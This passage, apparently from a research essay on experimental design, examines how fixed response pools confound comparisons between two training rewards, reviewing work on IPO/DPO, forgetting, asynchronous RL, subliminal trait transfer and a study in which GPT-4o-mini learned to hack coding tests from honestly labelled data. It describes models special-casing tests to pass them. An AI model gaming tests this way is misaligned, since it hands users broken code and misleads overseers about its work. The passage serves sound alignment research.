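measures how much training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. As Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, both methods minimise the average of $f(\beta m)$, with $f(z)=(z-\tfrac12)^2$ for IPO and $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ for DPO. IPO thus pushes every margin towards $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, which means making the winner about 148 times more probable relative to the loser than it was at the start.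 DPO has no target and keeps pushing, though ever more weakly. (The main text of the paper prints IPO's target as $\beta/2$, but only the appendix's version makes a larger $\beta$ hold the model closer to its starting point, as the paper says it should.)

To change the reward, the experimenter only has to relabel which response in each pair wins. The four responses above form six pairs, and two of them get different labels under the two rewards. The printed answers beat both the correct function and the buggy one under the flawed reward, but lose to both under the intended reward. The other four pairs get the same labels in both runs. The learners also share their prompts, responses, batch order and number of updates, so the effect of relabelling is close to the controlled direct effect. However, relabelling discards the size of the rewards, since a difference of 0.1 produces the same label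 as a difference of 1.

The trained model's own responses are much less controlled. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses in a pair, and that margin can grow while both become less likely. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in their dataset became less likely during training in every type of run, with the largest drop when the model trained on stored pairs. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones that neither reward has scored. Two learners could therefore come to differ in ways that neither reward favours, much as offline agents do when they extrapolate to untried actions.

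### Filtering changes the data again

Filtered fine-tuning discards responses that score below a threshold and trains the model to imitate the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. The intended reward keeps the correct function and the buggy one, while the flawed reward keeps the correct function and the printed answers. The two learners therefore imitate different text, even though the pool of responses was the same. The mix of prompts can differ too, because on a prompt where only printed answers pass the visible tests, the learner trained with the flawed reward gets an example and the other may get none.

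Researchers should state whether they count the pool or the filtered set as the data, because this determines whether the comparison still holds the data fixed. If the pool is the data, the filter is part of the learning method, and the comparison measures a fixed-data effect. If the filtered set is the data, the reward acts only by changing the data, because imitation does not use the rewards.

A stricter reward also moves the model further, even if it favours the same kind of response. The distance between two models is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, which is zero when they give every response the same probability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that filtering a model's own responses by a pass-or-fail reward produces the distribution nearest to the original model among all those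 that always pass. Their proof implies that this distance is $-\log p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the share of the original model's responses that pass. It is 0.69 if half pass and 2.3 if a tenth do.

An experimenter can reduce these differences by keeping the same number of responses per prompt and using only prompts where each reward accepts at least one response. But restricting the prompts this way drops those on which only a shortcut passes, where the two rewards may disagree most. Reporting the comparison both with and without those prompts is safer.

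### The same loss with fresh or stored responses

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model learns better when it writes the responses it trains on. They used four public collections of human preferences: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chat Arena, a website where people compare chatbots side by side. For each collection, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel every pair of responses in place of human judges.

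The offline learner, with 770 million parameters, was trained on these relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online learner used the same loss and started from the same model, but generated two new responses to each prompt, and a second preference model, the proxy, chose between them. The proxy was trained on the same relabelled pairs, so the online learner had no extra information about the golden model's preferences.

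Tang and colleagues scored each learner by having the golden model compare the learner's responses with those of a fixed, strong baseline on 2,048 prompts. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model, so that a method couldn't look better just because it had changed the model more.

The win rate rose and then fell as the learner moved away from its starting point with both methods, because each was optimising an imperfect stand-in for the golden model. The online learner generally won more often at a given KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, with larger differences for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline learner probably doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for it but used a single configuration for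 the online learner.

One possible reason is coverage, since the online learner's responses came from a series of models and may have been more varied. Tang and colleagues therefore saved everything the online learner had written, with the proxy's labels, and trained offline learners on it. Training on this data in its original order should repeat the online run, and it nearly did. The losses agreed to within about 0.1% for much of training, then drifted apart slightly because of numerical noise in the hardware. This took considerable care, because losing one or two batches or tokenizing the same text differently made the learning curves diverge drastically.

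They then shuffled the saved data, so the offline learner still had every prompt, response and label from the online run, but in random order. On most of the datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline learner, so coverage alone doesn't explain the gap. Chat Arena was the likely exception, with results close to the online learner's. The researchers report that performance dropped only once the order was sufficiently random.

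Tang and colleagues call the shuffled version a tandem experiment, after the Atari work, although the Atari learners kept the order of the batches and differed in their starting weights. With shuffling, an early update may use responses that the learner would not have written until thousands of steps later. A comparison that holds the data fixed therefore needs to hold their order fixed too.

### Better responses did not make a better dataset

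The shuffled data included many mediocre responses from early in the run. To test whether these were to blame, Tang and colleagues had the finished online model write both responses in every pair and the golden model label each pair. Offline learners trained on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, even though the model that wrote the responses had a high win rate.

In theory, offline IPO should produce a better model than the one that wrote its data. But the theory assumes that the model that wrote the data gives some probability to every possible response, and in practice it concentrates on a small part of them. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. The ordinary offline dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the starting model had learned to imitate the responses in it. A pool of responses is apparently useful when it is close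 to what the learner would write at the start of training.

A learner can be treated as a classifier that prefers whichever response in a pair has gained more probability. By this measure, offline learners picked the right winner in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs. Online learners did slightly worse than chance, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy on the pairs was nearly unrelated to the win rate, so how well each learner fits its labels is not a sound basis for comparing two rewards.

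The size of the gap depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the winning response in each pair, shuffled online data did about as well as fresh responses. An experimenter using stored data from a real run may therefore do better with imitation than with a contrastive loss. Training larger models, with up to 11 billion parameters, also narrowed the gap between shuffled and fresh data on two of three tasks. The gap for ordinary offline data closed more slowly. These models were small even in 2024, and the researchers caution that results with the best models might differ.

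Switching from fresh to stored responses changes what a model learns even if the reward stays the same, so comparing two rewards requires a run on the stored responses with each, as in tandem training. But finding no difference between those runs may only mean that the stored responses were hard to learn from. For instance, two quite different rewards might both leave the learner about where it started if it trains on pairs from the finished online model.

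### What stored responses make a model forget

Using stored responses also affects abilities that the training didn't target. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. A response earned 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. One set of models learned from fresh responses with GRPO. A second imitated correct responses that each model had written before training, and a third imitated correct responses from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models after training.

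| Model and training task | Own stored responses | Larger model's stored responses | Fresh responses (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

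The runs in every column used the same rule for what counts as correct. The first column shows filtered fine-tuning, as described above, with a pool of responses from the starting model. Reinforcement learning with the same rule caused almost no forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also removed some of the other differences between GRPO and imitation. Dropping the penalty on moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's advantage estimates, also caused little forgetting. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's general knowledge score by 8.6 points without lowering its performance elsewhere. Imitating the larger model's responses raised the score by 11.1 points but lowered performance elsewhere by 38.5 points.

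Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing fresh and stored responses, each with and without wrong answers as negative examples. On science questions, both methods with fresh responses kept more of a Qwen model's earlier abilities than either method with stored ones. Negative examples made little difference. However, GPT-4o wrote the correct stored answers, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of using old responses from the effect of using another model's. The first column of the table helps separate the two, because those responses were the model's own and still caused forgetting.

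One explanation concerns where the training examples come from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes imitation as sampling from a target distribution and reinforcement learning as sampling from the model being trained. A model trained by imitation has to assign probability to whatever the target contains, even text it would rarely produce. A model that learns from its own responses can shift probability among responses it already produces. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated policy that had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Imitation moved the new peak to its target but reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while learning from its own samples left the old peak largely intact. With a single peak, imitation caused slightly less forgetting, and when the new task was far enough away, both methods caused forgetting.

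Stored responses do not always cause forgetting. In a small image task, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded a network for classifying a handwritten digit as even or odd, and accepted any digit of the same parity as a correct answer. They calculated which correct labels stayed closest to the network's original predictions and trained it to imitate those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. When trained to imitate a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning, it matched that network's results. Forgetting therefore depends on which responses the pool contains, and a carefully chosen pool can avoid it.

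Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image task and 71% in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52, and it did not hold between the two kinds of stored responses. For Llama 1B on general knowledge, training on the model's own responses produced a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's responses (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting. Matching two runs on KL divergence therefore does not guarantee equal forgetting.

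The side effects can be severe. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained to imitate solutions to the arithmetic puzzle, its win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle it was 42.0%. Chen and colleagues' measure of forgetting also includes two sets of safety tests. If a model gives more harmful answers after training on a stored pool, the damage may come from the method rather than the reward. Repeating the training with the other reward would show whether it does.

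Refreshing the pool of responses periodically solves much of the problem. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new responses before each pass through the prompts, imitation reached a similar or higher score on the target task with little or no forgetting. Imitating the stored responses from a GRPO run also worked nearly as well as GRPO itself, which agrees with what Tang and colleagues found when they imitated the winners in shuffled online data.

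### Slightly old responses

Reasoning models write long responses, so training is faster if some machines keep generating with slightly outdated weights while others update the model. This asynchronous training has produced a good deal of recent evidence on how much the age of a response matters.

*GAC* (2026) compares GRPO on fresh responses with several methods at a staleness of 16, where 0 means fully on-policy. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, established corrections for old data lost 4 to 5 points of average accuracy over seven reasoning benchmarks. The paper's own method, which controls how gradients align, scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for GRPO on fresh responses. At a staleness of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed, but the new method stayed stable. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics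 and code while using fewer samples.

Training on old responses therefore doesn't have to lower a model's score, and part of the gap that Tang and colleagues measured is probably due to the loss function they used. But asynchronous training keeps replacing its responses, so it is much closer to on-policy learning than to training on a fixed pool. Two models could also solve the same number of problems but behave differently, for example in how often they take shortcuts.

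Results from stored responses also depend on how the algorithm corrects for their age. Importance weights adjust how much an old response counts, but *COPC* (2026) points out that a token's advantage still depends on how the old model finished the response. A token may look bad because the old model failed after a good start from which the current model would have succeeded. Correcting both the weight and the advantage beat the best other asynchronous method by 2.03 points on mathematics with tools and 2.77 on search. *AsyncOPD* (2026), which studies students that learn from a teacher's scores of the students' own responses, finds that the same old responses can affect different loss functions differently. Researchers who compare two rewards on stored responses should therefore repeat the comparison with a second algorithm before attributing the result to the rewards.

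### Whose responses fill the pool

Even if every response in the pool is scored with both rewards, the pool still reflects the model that generated it. A learner trained on those responses can pick up traits of that model that neither reward measures.

The strangest evidence is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises how they prompted a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which contained no mention of the trait. The student sometimes acquired it anyway, naming the cat as its favourite animal and beginning answers with puns about purring.

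Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers reproduced it in a small Gemma model. Researchers generally expect the effect when the teacher and student have the same base model, but they dispute how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results with GPT models hard to interpret.

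This effect can distort reward comparisons because the pool usually comes from the same base model as the learners. Suppose a model trained on the flawed reward generates the pool, and both learners then train on those responses. If a disposition can pass through number sequences, it can presumably pass through code, and the intended reward cannot filter out a disposition that leaves no visible sign in a response. Both learners may then misbehave at similar rates. The experimenter would conclude that the choice of reward hardly matters, even though the flawed reward influenced both learners through the pool.

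### A reward hacker from correct labels

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) demonstrated a less mysterious version in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A response counted as a hack if it included special code to pass a particular test. To generate the pool of responses, they told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and 28% of the responses were hacks.

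The researchers sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones, removed any remaining hacks, and checked the result by hand, finding two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest solutions. They trained one model on these examples with the instruction still in the prompt and another without it, then tested both on new problems of the same kind.

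The model trained with the instruction hacked less than before. The model trained without it hacked significantly more than the original model, even though it had imitated only honest solutions. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the instruction. As a reader of the post objected, that last comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because a model that trains with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

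The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the solutions, since the filter checked only the code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered a workaround for the faulty test and then wrote the correct function. With the instruction removed, nothing in the prompt explains such reasoning, and training makes the model more inclined to think this way unprompted.

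To test how much of this effect came from subliminal learning, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot before this training. In every model, though, training on the examples without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so some of the effect doesn't depend on sharing a base model with the model that wrote them. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the examples, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

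The experiment covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, with very few examples. The researchers did not train a model on the solutions alone, which would be the most direct test of whether the reasoning is responsible. They agreed with readers that this would be valuable. They also think their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

Even so, it shows that a fixed pool of responses and a perfect filter don't determine what a model learns. The two GPT-4o-mini models imitated honest solutions from the same source, but their hacking rates moved in opposite directions because of a prompt. Experimenters who store responses should also store the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, and train with it under both rewards unless they are testing the effect of changing the prompt. They should also apply each reward to the reasoning and the answer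 separately, to see which one a filter selects on.

### Checking what the pool contributes

A third learner that uses neither reward can show how the pool alone affects behaviour. For filtered fine-tuning, it imitates the same number of responses as the other learners, but they are drawn at random from the pool. For pairs, a coin toss picks each winner. These runs serve the same purpose as the zero-reward controls for the survival instinct. If the random learner takes a shortcut far more often than the original model did, the increase comes from the pool or the training method rather than from either reward.

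The random learner does not separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the method, so a second pool is useful. One pool can come from the starting model and the other from a model with a different base. If both rewards produce fewer shortcuts on the second pool, the model that wrote the first pool probably influenced the result. The two pools should cover the same prompts and contain shortcuts about equally often, since otherwise a difference in content could explain the result.

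The starting model is the natural choice to generate the pool, because neither reward has shaped it and its responses are close to what both learners produce at first. But the pool lacks responses that would have emerged only later in training, and it soon becomes outdated. Letting each learner refresh its own pool, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, would prevent much of the forgetting, but the reward would again affect the data.

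A compromise is to train both learners on a pool of responses from both. At regular intervals, each learner writes the same number of responses to the same prompts, then trains on the whole pool with its own reward. The data depend on both rewards but are identical for the two learners at every stage. Half of each learner's data is its own, which was enough to close the gap in Atari. This is a proposal, not an established method. Its obvious weakness is that two learners with the same base model would be imitating each other, so a disposition that one acquires from its reward could pass to the other and make the rewards look more alike than they are.
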